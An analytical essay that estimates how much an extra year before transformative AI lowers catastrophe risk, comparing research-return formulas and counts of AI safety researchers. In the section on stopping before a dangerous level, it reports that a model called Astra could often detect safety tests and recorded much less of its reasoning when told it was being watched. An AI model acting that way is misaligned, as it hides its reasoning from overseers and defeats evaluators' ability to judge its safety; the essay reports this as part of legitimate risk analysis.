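# Estimating the safety value of an extra year before transformative AI

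## Defining the year that is to be valued

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters call the time left until TAI arrives the timeline, and their estimates run from a couple of years to two decades or more. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reported that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* includes a "long timelines" case in which AI takes over AI research only around 2045.

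Forecasts often concern a narrower event that should come before TAI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, tracks the "automated coder", which it defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works there, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. His reasons included a new version of the benchmark behind the forecast and results from newly tested models. This revision reflected new information about the date, whereas the value of a year concerns an actual delay, in which TAI arrives later than it otherwise would have.

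Catastrophe risk here means the probability that the arrival of TAI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Amodei also worries about serious economic disruption and criminals using AI for cyberattacks, but these count only if they lead to one of those two outcomes.

More time would lower this risk partly because it allows more research. Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is a young field, and with an extra year it could train more people and try more methods. This kind of work also tends to run late. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its output, planned a version for language models for the first half of 2018. He later estimated that his schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic.

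Extra time also helps the companies apply what researchers already know. Making a given model safe costs money and delays its release, a burden known in the field as the alignment tax. *Slowing AI Crunch Time*, a short post on what extra time is good for, lists the chance to pay this tax among the main benefits. It also lists government responses to AI, with the caveat that they are "not obviously good", only good in expectation. Amodei worries more about how quickly governments respond. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. In four years, he points out, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

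In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes safety progress (the ability to build more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track how dangerous the next step is), and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). A society gets the extra year through restraint, and most of the year's value depends on how far safety progress and risk evaluation advance during it.

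### The quantity and its units

Write R(T) for the catastrophe risk if TAI arrives in year T. The value of a year is

R(T) − R(T+1),

the fall in risk when TAI arrives one year later. It comes in percentage points. If the risk is 20% with arrival in 2031 and 18% with arrival in 2032, the year is worth 2 points. The relative reduction is the same fall as a share of the starting risk, here a tenth.

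Proportional reductions in risk are easy to confuse with reductions in percentage points. Suppose a pessimist who puts the risk at 80% and an optimist who puts it at 5% both believe that an extra year removes a tenth of it. The year is then worth 8 percentage points to the pessimist and half a point to the optimist, a sixteenfold difference. So a claim that "a year cuts the risk by 10%" has no definite size unless the reader knows the starting risk or knows that the speaker meant percentage points.

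Since nobody knows T, the value of pushing the whole forecast back by a year is an average, the sum over all T of p(T) × [R(T) − R(T+1)], where p(T) is the probability assigned to each possible year. The value of a longer delay is the sum of the values of its years. Ten years are worth R(T) − R(T+10), so a drop from 20% to 10% over a decade averages 1 percentage point a year, though the whole drop might come in the first two years or the last two. The shape of R depends on the formula chosen for it. R(T+1) could even be larger than R(T) if a delay let careless developers overtake careful ones.

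R can't be taken directly from people's forecasts, because worlds where TAI comes late differ from ours in other ways. If a forecaster thinks the risk is 50% if TAI comes in 2030 and 30% if it comes in 2045, it doesn't follow that fifteen years of delay would remove 20 points. In Forethought's long-timelines case, the safety community has had twenty more years to build up understanding and resources, which a delay would plausibly bring about. But in that case China and the United States are also about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is slower once AI automates its own research. The slower takeoff may simply be a sign that AI turned out to be hard to build, and a treaty that postponed easy-to-build AI would not make it hard to build. The formula needs the risk in the same world with the date moved, so every value of a year has to be given with its route, meaning the cause of the later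 arrival.

R deliberately covers TAI alone. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) asks a broader question, whether people should want artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) sooner or later. It answers in terms of total existential risk, which it defines as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe from any source over time. Wars and pandemics that happen during the wait are counted later, as drawbacks of waiting.

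R also leaves out the extra year of life that everyone gains if a catastrophe comes a year later. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that $300 million in extra funding would save about 30,000 lives, which is very roughly $0.50 per day of life. With a 10% chance of extinction and a world population rounded up to ten billion, one day's delay yields a billion expected days of life, worth about $500 million at that price. This benefit would exist even if the delay did nothing for safety and R(T+1) equaled R(T), so it isn't a safety benefit.

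### Four things called "an extra year"

People who argue over the value of an extra year often have different years in mind. To illustrate, suppose safety work starts in January 2027, AI good enough to speed up safety research ("helper AI") arrives in January 2030, and transformative AI (TAI) arrives in January 2031.

| Meaning of "an extra year" | Helper AI arrives | TAI arrives | Months with helper AI before TAI | Years of safety work in all |
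|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting schedule) | Jan 2030 | Jan 2031 | 12 | 4 |
| Later arrival, same approach | Jan 2031 | Jan 2032 | 12 | 5 |
| Slower approach | Oct 2030 | Jan 2032 | 15 | 5 |
| Stop just before a dangerous level | Jan 2030 | Jan 2032 | 24 | 5 |
| Earlier start of safety work | Jan 2030 | Jan 2031 | 12 | 5 |

All four versions give five years of safety work. An estimate that counts only researcher-years will therefore assign them the same value, which is probably wrong.

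If TAI arrives a year later through the same approach, the final run-up is just as fast, and the added year goes to research with weak systems. How much weak systems limit that research depends on the kind of research. Christiano expected some of his follow-up methods, which use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, to start working on a fairly small language model, but they needed one about two orders of magnitude larger. An extra year early on would have given those methods more attention, but on models too small for them.

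A slower approach lengthens the period before transformative AI. The table lengthens it evenly, so the time with helper AI grows only from 12 months to 15; slowing only the last part would add more of that time. Kokotajlo has something like this in mind in the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. He would like an American president to seek a deal with China whose first principle is to "buy time", by which he means steady research with progress every year instead of an intelligence explosion, the runaway phase in which AI rapidly improves AI.

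Stopping just before a dangerous level puts the whole year at the end, when the most capable safe systems are available to study and to help. In theory, this is the most valuable of the four options. But it requires knowing where the dangerous level is, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes how hard that has become. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after its Astra model proved extremely good at hacking. In safety tests, Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Stopping just before a dangerous level would require better tests than these.

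Starting safety work earlier doesn't change T, so strictly it is outside the formula. It still belongs in the comparison, because people who say "we need another year" sometimes mean they wish the field had begun sooner, and a funder can buy something close to an earlier start by hiring now. This gives the researchers their fifth year, but gives legislatures no extra time unless lawmakers start early too.

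None of the four definitions refers to a year without AI. As 80,000 Hours points out, people would keep using existing models even if companies stopped building more powerful ones.

### Who needs the number

A company needs an estimate of the year's value when deciding whether to hold back a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up. He wants "wise use of the time we gain", which presupposes that the time has value and could be wasted.

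Governments need an estimate of what an extra year is worth to decide how long a slowdown to negotiate. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo argues in Axios' *First look* (2026) that this would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. His colleague Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He concludes that an international deal is likely necessary, since the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown required. If he is right, the risk would still be large after one extra year, but that doesn't determine how much the year helped. If ten years are needed, one year could remove a tenth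 of the problem, or almost none of it until the other nine follow.

The value of an extra year also matters to people choosing a career. Akash (2022) made the case for buying time in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Linch, a commenter, replied that with perhaps 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities, buying time looks a hundred times less efficient than doing alignment research. The reasoning seems to be that a person who cancels the work of one capabilities researcher delays AI by one part in 30,000, so a year of that effort gives the 300 alignment researchers a hundredth of a researcher-year in total, whereas joining them adds a whole one. This holds only if an extra year is worth exactly the alignment research done in it. To the extent that the year also helps legislatures, or lets a company absorb the alignment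 tax, buying time does better than Linch's ratio, though these benefits would have to be large to close a hundredfold gap.

The last group is anyone whose work speeds AI up as a side effect, which includes many safety researchers. Christiano is the best-documented case because he tried to estimate the effect. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and perhaps shortened timelines by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.

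Oliver Habryka, replying to Christiano, thought RLHF had sped up AI far more, because he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success and thought ChatGPT had drawn something like $10 billion into AI. Christiano first found that figure unreasonable, but was probably happy to agree once Habryka clarified that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size might speed things up by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted a single year. His overall guess for the effect of ChatGPT's release was one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen, since he expected the new money to target advanced AI more directly than most AI investment does and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

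They differed partly on replaceability. Christiano believed that others would soon have built the same thing, so the release only closed a gap between what models could do and what the public thought they could do. A similar dispute arose over Anthropic. One critic guessed that the company's effect was three to five months, mostly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had likely come out earlier than they would have without it. The reply was that a product arriving some months early does not mean TAI will arrive that many months early. The critic answered that early releases compound by attracting money and talent, so the product's head start is a lower limit on the effect. Nobody has measured any of this, and all the figures are guesses by people with a stake in the argument.

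If an extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, an extra week lowers it by about 0.02 points, assuming that the value spreads evenly over the year. Christiano's few days of RLHF work then added about 0.01 points of risk, and the ChatGPT release added 0.02 to 0.08 points on his estimate and 0.15 to 0.3 on Habryka's. A risk of 0.02 points is one chance in 5,000, so if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, it would mean 1.6 million deaths in expectation. If a year is worth 5 points, all these figures are five times larger, and if it is worth a tenth of a point, they are ten times smaller.

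The weak spot is the assumption that every week is worth the same. Christiano did not think the speed-up did much harm, partly because little work to reduce AI risk was going on in any given week of 2018, so losing a week then mattered little. On this view, weeks grow more valuable as the field grows and as researchers get systems close enough to the dangerous ones to learn from. By November 2026 he gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year and called on AI companies to pause part of their capability research, according to a Japanese report carried by HeadTopics, a news aggregator. If weeks do gain value near the end, the weeks he was then asking for are worth far more than any lost to the speed-up.

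The opposite view is that early time is more valuable, because the first researchers in a field find the easiest results, early work trains everyone who comes after, and adding a year to three is proportionally a bigger change than adding a year to thirty. Someone who holds this view should regret each week lost around 2020 more than a week lost today. The harm from a shortened timeline therefore depends on whether a year gains or loses value as TAI comes closer.

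## Choosing a formula that links research effort to risk

TAI will arrive only once, so nobody can observe the shape of R(T), and anyone making an estimate has to choose a formula for it. The usual starting point is to treat making TAI safe as a research problem that needs an unknown amount of work. The value of an extra year is then how much it raises the chance of finishing that work before TAI arrives.

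### Logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, derived the standard formula in an essay on problems whose difficulty nobody knows. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (an old unsolved question about prime numbers) and describing human values concretely. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people could estimate its cost fairly well. For simplicity, he assumes that each problem is completely solved once researchers have done a certain amount of work, D, and not solved at all before then.

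What people don't know is D's order of magnitude. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that someone is in this position if there is no number X for which they would put more than a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X. Such a person has little reason to think that 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years (a researcher-year is one person's full-time research for a year) is a likelier answer than 10,000 to 100,000. Giving every tenfold band the same probability makes D "log-uniform". If a is the least work that could plausibly be enough and b is the most, the chance that z researcher-years will do is

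ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

Now let S be the research stock, meaning all the safety research done so far, and let L be the labour that one more year adds. The year raises the chance of success by

ln((S+L)/a) / ln(b/a) − ln(S/a) / ln(b/a) = ln((S+L)/S) / ln(b/a).

The a in the numerators cancels, so the benefit depends only on the proportion by which the year enlarges the stock of research. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000. Each doubling adds the same chance of success, a pattern called logarithmic returns.

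For illustration, let a be 1,000 researcher-years and b be 1,000,000, so that ln(b/a) is 6.91 and each doubling of the stock adds 10 percentage points. Suppose 600 people work on safety and their number grows 21% a year (the next section covers the actual headcount). If the field has always grown at that rate, its stock is the headcount divided by ln 1.21, or 600/0.191, which is about 3,150 researcher-years. Another year of this growth multiplies the stock by 1.21 and so adds 0.191/6.91, or 2.8 points. These are points of success in research. Converting them into points of catastrophe risk takes another step, covered in the worked estimate.

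| Labour during the year | Researcher-years added | Stock at the end | Gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 21% a year | 660 | 3,810 | 2.8 points |
| Frozen at 600, first year | 600 | 3,750 | 2.5 points |
| Frozen at 600, second year | 600 | 4,350 | 2.1 points |
| Frozen at 600, tenth year | 600 | 9,150 | 1.0 points |
| Tripled to 1,800 for the year | 1,800 | 4,950 | 6.5 points |
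| Tenfold, 6,000 for the year | 6,000 | 9,150 | 15.4 points |

With steady growth, every later year is also worth 2.8 points until the stock reaches b, about thirty years on. With a frozen headcount, each year is worth less than the last, because the same 600 researcher-years add proportionally less to a larger stock. A year is worth more than the one before only if labour grows faster than the stock, which requires the field's growth to accelerate.

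AI that speeds up safety research could cause that kind of acceleration. But the gain comes from the jump in labour and fades if labour then stays level. If labour rose tenfold and stayed there, the first year would be worth 15.4 points, the second 7.3 and the third 4.8. So on this formula, a year just before TAI is worth more than a year now only if safety labour is rising sharply at that time. If the rise had ended two years earlier, much of the benefit would be gone.

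Diminishing returns make an early researcher-year more valuable here, but not an early calendar year, contrary to a common intuition. In the example, one extra researcher-year today adds about 0.0046 points. Ten years later it adds about 0.0007 points, because the stock is nearly seven times as large. But there are also nearly seven times as many researchers, so the calendar year still adds 2.8 points.

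In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) found that the choice between these two units could reverse practical advice. He compared safety work aimed at scenarios where AI comes within twenty years with work aimed at those where it comes in the following fifty. In his first model, extra work today has no effect on how much work others do later, so a unit of work counts for more where the total will be small. In his second, extra work today makes the whole field proportionally larger from then on. With logarithmic returns, the benefit is then the same whenever the world needs the solution. He used median guesses from colleagues at the institute as inputs. Work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the later one under the first model, but work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable under the second. He built the models to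 err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The 2.8-point estimate depends on the growth rate and, about equally, on the width of the range from a to b. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the field's people and much of its money, at 10% to 25% a year. Those rates would make a year worth 1.4 to 3.2 points. A range of three tenfold bands gives each band a 33% chance, slightly above Cotton-Barratt's 30% limit, so someone truly ignorant of the difficulty should use a wider range. Six bands would halve the value of the year to 1.4 points. Few people would defend a range much wider than that, so a wrong guess about difficulty probably changes the answer by a factor of about two, which is modest for this subject.

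The 2.8 points also need an upward correction, because they are the gain as someone would have judged it before the work began, when they would have given a one-in-six chance that 3,150 researcher-years would be enough. If researchers have done that much and know that they haven't succeeded, Cotton-Barratt's update removes the part of the range below S and spreads its probability over the rest. The denominator becomes ln(b/S), and the year is worth 3.3 points. This figure rises with each further year without a solution, and after ten such years of steady growth, the next year would offer a 4.9% chance. A planner deciding today about a long delay should still count every year in it as 3.3 points, because the later rise happens only if the earlier years fail.

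### Whether real research behaves this way

If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be linear over time. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt collects evidence for this pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has also stayed roughly level despite exponentially rising spending, although this may have causes other than the easy discoveries being made first.

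The argument for a single problem is about what to expect in advance, and doesn't imply that progress will look smooth in hindsight. Cotton-Barratt shows that progress across a whole field of problems often should look smooth. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that difficulty isn't strongly linked to benefit, and that no single discovery is far more important than the others. If researchers then take the easiest problems first, each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as many problems as the last, so solving them brings about the same total benefit but takes ten times the effort.

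Real researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so he also tried the other extreme, in which they work on every problem at once. In a model with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of work cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4. Logarithmic returns would have cut it by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that the gap matters much in practice, because it appears when most of the model's problems have been solved and its workers concentrate on the few that remain, whereas a real field usually finds new questions.

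It is less clear that alignment meets the third condition. If one insight would solve most of alignment, the single-problem version applies, and steady progress on the smaller problems is weak evidence of how near that insight is. If safety is mostly many separate fixes, the field version applies, and output per year should show the pattern.

A bigger worry is that AI safety is young. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under square-root returns, quadrupling the total doubles the output, so returns diminish much more slowly than under the logarithmic rule. A field with square-root returns that grew 21% a year would make 10% more progress each year than the year before (the square root of 1.21 is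 1.1), so an extra year would be worth more as TAI came closer, even without any acceleration. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain guide to progress, but he expects the logarithmic rule to be least accurate in young fields, where returns are probably higher.

Measuring progress directly is one way to avoid guessing a and b. In Cotton-Barratt's example, spending on medical research grows 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in the total adds about 0.6 months. If alignment had a measure like life expectancy, researchers could estimate the value of a year from the field's recent progress, without a theory of how difficult the problem is. If a growing workforce produced important results at a constant rate, that would support logarithmic returns, while a rising rate would support something closer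 to the square root.

### A straight line from 50%

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the best-known attempt to put a single number on a year's delay, uses a simpler formula. It sets the risk at 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 and lowers it by about one percentage point for each further year of alignment research. The 50% figure is a guess between two others. The risk might be 90% or more with no alignment work at all, and the philosopher Toby Ord had estimated it at 10% for the century, assuming humanity makes a serious effort.

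The paper estimates the slope in two ways. The first is to estimate progress over a short period and extrapolate, which gives one point a year. The second is to estimate how long the whole problem would take, which gives 50 years. Since 50 points over 50 years is one point a year, these are the same guess in different units, and their agreement isn't evidence for either.

The paper uses a straight line because it expects three effects to balance. Returns diminish as researchers use up the easy results, but the number of researchers grows, and their work becomes more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones. The paper adds that progress will be linear on average even if it isn't linear from year to year. But any curve has an average slope, and that average doesn't show how much the next year is worth.

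In comments on the paper, a reviewer objected to the straight line. He would be very surprised if going from 50% to 49% took about as long as going from 2% to 1%, "unless the research pool grows exponentially". Under logarithmic returns, exponential growth does produce a straight line, so the logarithmic formula provides the argument that the paper lacks. With the illustrative range above, a field growing about 12% a year would need fifty years to cover the rest of the range. The reply to the reviewer conceded that the paper may have underestimated diminishing returns, and a later version of its graph shows an exponentially falling curve beside the line.

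A rough figure was enough for the paper, which compared one point a year with about 0.003 points a year of risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and other background dangers. The first is about 300 times the second, so an error of a factor of ten in either direction would not change which is larger. The same error matters much more to someone deciding whether to use up a year of a company's lead.

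### Researchers who duplicate one another

The table contains an odd result. Ten years of work by 600 people and one year of work by 6,000 people both end with a stock of 9,150 researcher-years, so both are worth 15.4 points. The formula treats people and time as interchangeable. In practice 6,000 people working at once would often try the same idea without knowing it, and would spend much of the year coordinating. (Some steps also have to wait for others, however many people are available. This is serial work, a separate limit that matters most near the end.)

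A simple repair is to replace the labour L with L^λ, where λ (lambda) is an exponent below 1. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers in a given year only doubles the useful work they do. The table below gives the values for λ = 0.5. The stock and the range from a to b are measured in the new units of useful work, and the range still spans three orders of magnitude.

| Labour | λ = 1 (no duplication) | λ = 0.5 |
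|---|---|---|
| One year, growing 21% | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| One year, frozen at 600 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| One year, tripled | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |
| One year, tenfold | 15.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Ten years, frozen at 600 | 15.4 points | 9.7 points |

Duplication halves the value of an ordinary year and cuts the value of a year with ten times the labour by three quarters. Ten years at 600 people are then worth more than twice as much as one year at 6,000. A lower λ therefore strengthens the case for adding time rather than people, and weakens the case that a surge of labour makes the last year especially valuable. Under steady growth, every year is still worth the same.

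Nobody has a good estimate of λ for safety research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* mentions "diseconomies of scale" and falling productivity per researcher but quantifies neither. It also mentions an opposing effect, which is that a larger pool of researchers is likely to contain better ones at the top. Periods when the number of researchers jumped would provide helpful evidence. λ is close to 1 if output rose almost in proportion, and low if output barely moved. Newcomers need time to learn the field, though, so an estimate taken too early would confuse training time with duplication. λ could be lower still for AI researchers, because a thousand copies of one model have had the same training and may tend to have the same ideas.

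### Risk that falls by a fixed share each year

Most models of when to launch superintelligence skip the research stock and let the risk shrink by a constant proportion:

p(t) = p0 × e^(−st),

where p0 is the risk today, t is the number of years until launch and s is the rate of safety progress. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this form and sets s = −ln(1 − f), where f is the share of the remaining risk that a year removes. If f is 10%, s is 0.105. Starting from 50%, the first year of delay is worth 5 points, the tenth is worth 1.9, and after ten years the risk is about 17%.

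Under this formula, each extra year cuts the risk by the same proportion, but by fewer percentage points than the year before. Gaining or losing a year therefore matters most when TAI would otherwise come soon and the risk is still high.

The fixed-share and logarithmic formulas are more closely related than they look. Cotton-Barratt also considers expressing ignorance about difficulty with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit b. After z units of failed work, the chance that one more unit succeeds is α/z, where the constant α (alpha) is larger for problems that are likely to be easier. If the research stock grows at a constant rate, the chance that the problem remains unsolved falls by a constant share each year. With 21% growth, an α of 0.55 gives a fall of 10% a year. The fixed-share formula therefore depends on the field's growth too, even though it has no term for researchers.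 If the headcount stopped growing at 600, the yearly fall would be 9% at first and under 4% by the tenth year.

The two formulas will be hard to tell apart from data for a while. Suppose both start at a 50% risk and lower it by 2.8 points in the first year. After ten years of steady growth, the logarithmic formula has removed 28 points and the fixed-share formula 22, a difference too small to detect with any measurement available today. The formulas differ most when little risk is left. Evidence for the fixed share would be a failure that becomes rarer by the same factor each year, such as harmful behaviour in 8% of tests, then 4%, then 2%, with no sign that the last few percent are harder to remove. If failures fall quickly and then level off, the fixed-share formula is too optimistic.

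Bostrom himself expects the rate of progress to vary. In a more elaborate version, progress is moderate until full AGI (AI about as capable as people across the board) exists. It is then very fast for the first weeks or months in which researchers can examine the real system, fast for about another year, and slower after that. Under this pattern, the most valuable year comes after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. He gives reasons for the pattern but no measurements.

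### Safety work that races against capability

All the formulas so far have a fixed amount of work to do. More capable systems might need more of it, because they can find ways around protections that held weaker ones. Let c be the factor by which the required work grows in a year, so that both a and b are multiplied by c. The value of the year becomes

[ln((S+L)/S) − ln c] / ln(b/a).

When the research stock grows 21% a year, a research requirement that grows 10% a year cuts the value of an extra year from 2.8 points to 1.4. If the requirement also grows 21%, the extra year has no value. If it grows 30%, the extra year raises risk by one point.

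Estimating c from the present speed of AI progress would be a mistake, because TAI is a level of capability, and the work needed to make that level safe does not obviously grow if the world reaches it in 2032 rather than 2031. If a delay simply holds capability back, c is 1 and the race does not affect the estimate. The race matters when the delay itself makes the arriving system more dangerous. For example, computing power might accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump afterwards. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build such a system, including some that cannot afford a safety team. If later research is instead easier because the models under study are closer to the dangerous ones, c is below 1 and the year is worth more than 2.8 points.

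Careful developers also race against careless ones. According to the 2022 paper, a developer who wants a safe superintelligence has to work out both how to build one and how to align it, while a careless developer only has to work out how to build one. The paper compares this to fusion, since hydrogen bombs existed by the 1950s but nobody yet generates electricity from controlled fusion. On this view, an extra year helps only if careful developers keep their lead through it.

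A 2020 working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner models the broader contest between dangerous technology and spending on safety. In Bostrom's summary, humanity is in a "time of perils", rich enough to invent ways of destroying itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth can then improve long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raises near-term risk. The model covers technology in general, and it applies to TAI only if safety funding follows general wealth. If safety funding instead rises because more capable AI alarms people, a pause in capability might also slow the funding.

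The relevant evidence is whether protections last from one generation of models to the next. If methods keep working with little change, c is close to 1. If researchers have to start over with each generation, they are in a race, and a year of work on today's models does little to make transformative systems safer.

### When the problem is insoluble or already solved

Every formula above that counts research effort assumes that some finite amount of work is enough. Cotton-Barratt warns that the Pareto distribution makes every problem solvable in the end, although some problems turn out to be impossible. The log-uniform range from a to b has the same flaw. A one-in-five chance that no method can align superintelligence lowers the value of an extra year from 2.8 points to 2.2. Each year without success also makes it more likely that no method exists. Once the stock reached 100,000 researcher-years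 without a solution, that one-in-five chance would have risen to 43%, and the value of another year would be 4.7 points, compared with 8.3 if a solution were certain to exist.

An extra year can still have value if the problem is insoluble, because governments could use it to agree not to build the system, and researchers could use it to show why governments should agree. Formulas based on the research stock include neither benefit, so the estimate would need a separate term for them.

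The formula also fails below a and above b. Below a, an extra year of research doesn't directly raise the chance of success, though it brings the field closer to the point where further work does. Above b, the formula gives a chance of success greater than 100%, so an estimator has to cap it at 100% and set the value of further research to zero. Known facts about the task can also change the shape of the curve between a and b. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem with a slow, repetitive solution that would certainly work at a cost of 100,000. The chance of success then follows the logarithmic curve until that solution is finished, when it jumps to 100%. If aligning TAI had such a fallback, the most valuable year would be the one in which researchers finished it, and the years before would look unproductive.

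Researchers might also have already found, without realising it, methods that would work. Cotton-Barratt's update for past failure applies only if people would have recognised success, which is doubtful in alignment when a model like Astra can often detect that it is being tested. If they wouldn't have, the update to 3.3 points is too large. If working methods already exist, more research on new ones would add nothing to safety, but a year spent checking the existing methods and getting companies to pay for using them could remove most of the remaining risk.

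## Counting the people and money in AI safety

The figures used in the examples so far, 600 safety researchers and growth of 21% a year, come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed the organisations he could find that work on AI safety, with the year each began and an estimate of its staff. He measured staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one. To estimate the number, he looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

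His technical list covers research on AI systems themselves and has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs, of which 67 organisations and 604 FTEs were still active in September 2025. The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50 people and Anthropic with 40. His non-technical list covers policy, governance and advocacy, and has 49 organisations and about 500 FTEs. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical people.

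McAleese then fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025. The number of technical organisations grew 24% a year and their staff 21%. He gives about 30% for non-technical staff, but says a straight line also fits those data well. Percentage growth along a straight line falls every year, so the 30% can only be an average.

### Why the growth rates disagree

Going from 300 technical staff to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year, and going from 400 people in all to 1,100 is 40%. The fitted 21% is lower partly because it averages over the slow decade before 2020, and partly because McAleese's method inflates the early years, which flattens the curve. Nobody counted the field every year, so he gave each organisation its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. In his model, for example, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. A reader who was around in 2015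 guessed that at most 30 people did this kind of research then, against about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

In 2022 he had assumed instead that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero to its current size. That gave growth of 28% a year and a forecast of 484 technical staff for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted. After the criticism he suggested returning to a similar rule, in which each organisation starts with one person and grows steadily. He added that this would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

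The choice matters a great deal, as anyone can check by applying both rules to his 2025 list:

| Basis for technical staff | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's two counts | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| The same, leaving out people outside listed organisations in 2022 | 220 | 604 | 40% |
| 2025 list, each organisation at full size from its founding | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| 2025 list, each organisation growing steadily from one person | 158 | 604 | 56% |

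The same list of organisations gives 16% or 56%, depending only on how fast they are assumed to have hired. The true figure is presumably between the two, since the count McAleese made in 2022 falls between 158 and 386.

The two rules also give different research stocks. Adding up the staff for every year gives about 2,900 researcher-years if organisations began at full size, close to the 3,150 in the earlier example, and about 1,600 if they grew from one person. A year's work by 604 people adds 21% to the larger stock and 38% to the smaller, so under the logarithmic formula the year is worth 2.8 points with the larger stock and 4.7 with the smaller.

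The table has a second row because the 2022 and 2025 counts cover different groups of people. The 2022 total seems to have included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. McAleese found them by going through six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post technical work. The 2025 list has a few individuals but no comparable group. Leaving those 80 or so people out of the 2022 total raises growth to 40%.

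The non-technical counts are even harder to compare. Going from 100 people to 500 in three years would mean growth of 71% a year, but 294 of the 489 staff in the 2025 table are listed under organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of these organisations hired a lot in between, while others probably just got a more generous estimate. For example, McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 4 people in 2022 and 25 in 2025.

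Readers corrected both counts. In 2022 one reader reviewed the non-technical list and cut it from 93 people to about 55, arguing that several organisations had few or no full-time safety researchers. McAleese deleted two organisations and lowered the numbers for others, but raised OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 technical researchers to 10 each. In 2025 a reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research competitions, appeared twice, with 10 people and with 40. Removing the duplicate and revising the estimate lowered the technical total from 645 to 629.

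Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising between editions. His estimate for 2016 had gone from under 50 people to more than 100, as if he were finding people who had been working on safety for years. If that pattern continued, the reader argued, the true 2025 figure for the technical field was probably 50% to 100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200 people. The argument is weaker than it looks because McAleese had also switched to counting organizations as fully staffed from their founding year, which would have raised the 2016 figure even if he had found nobody new.

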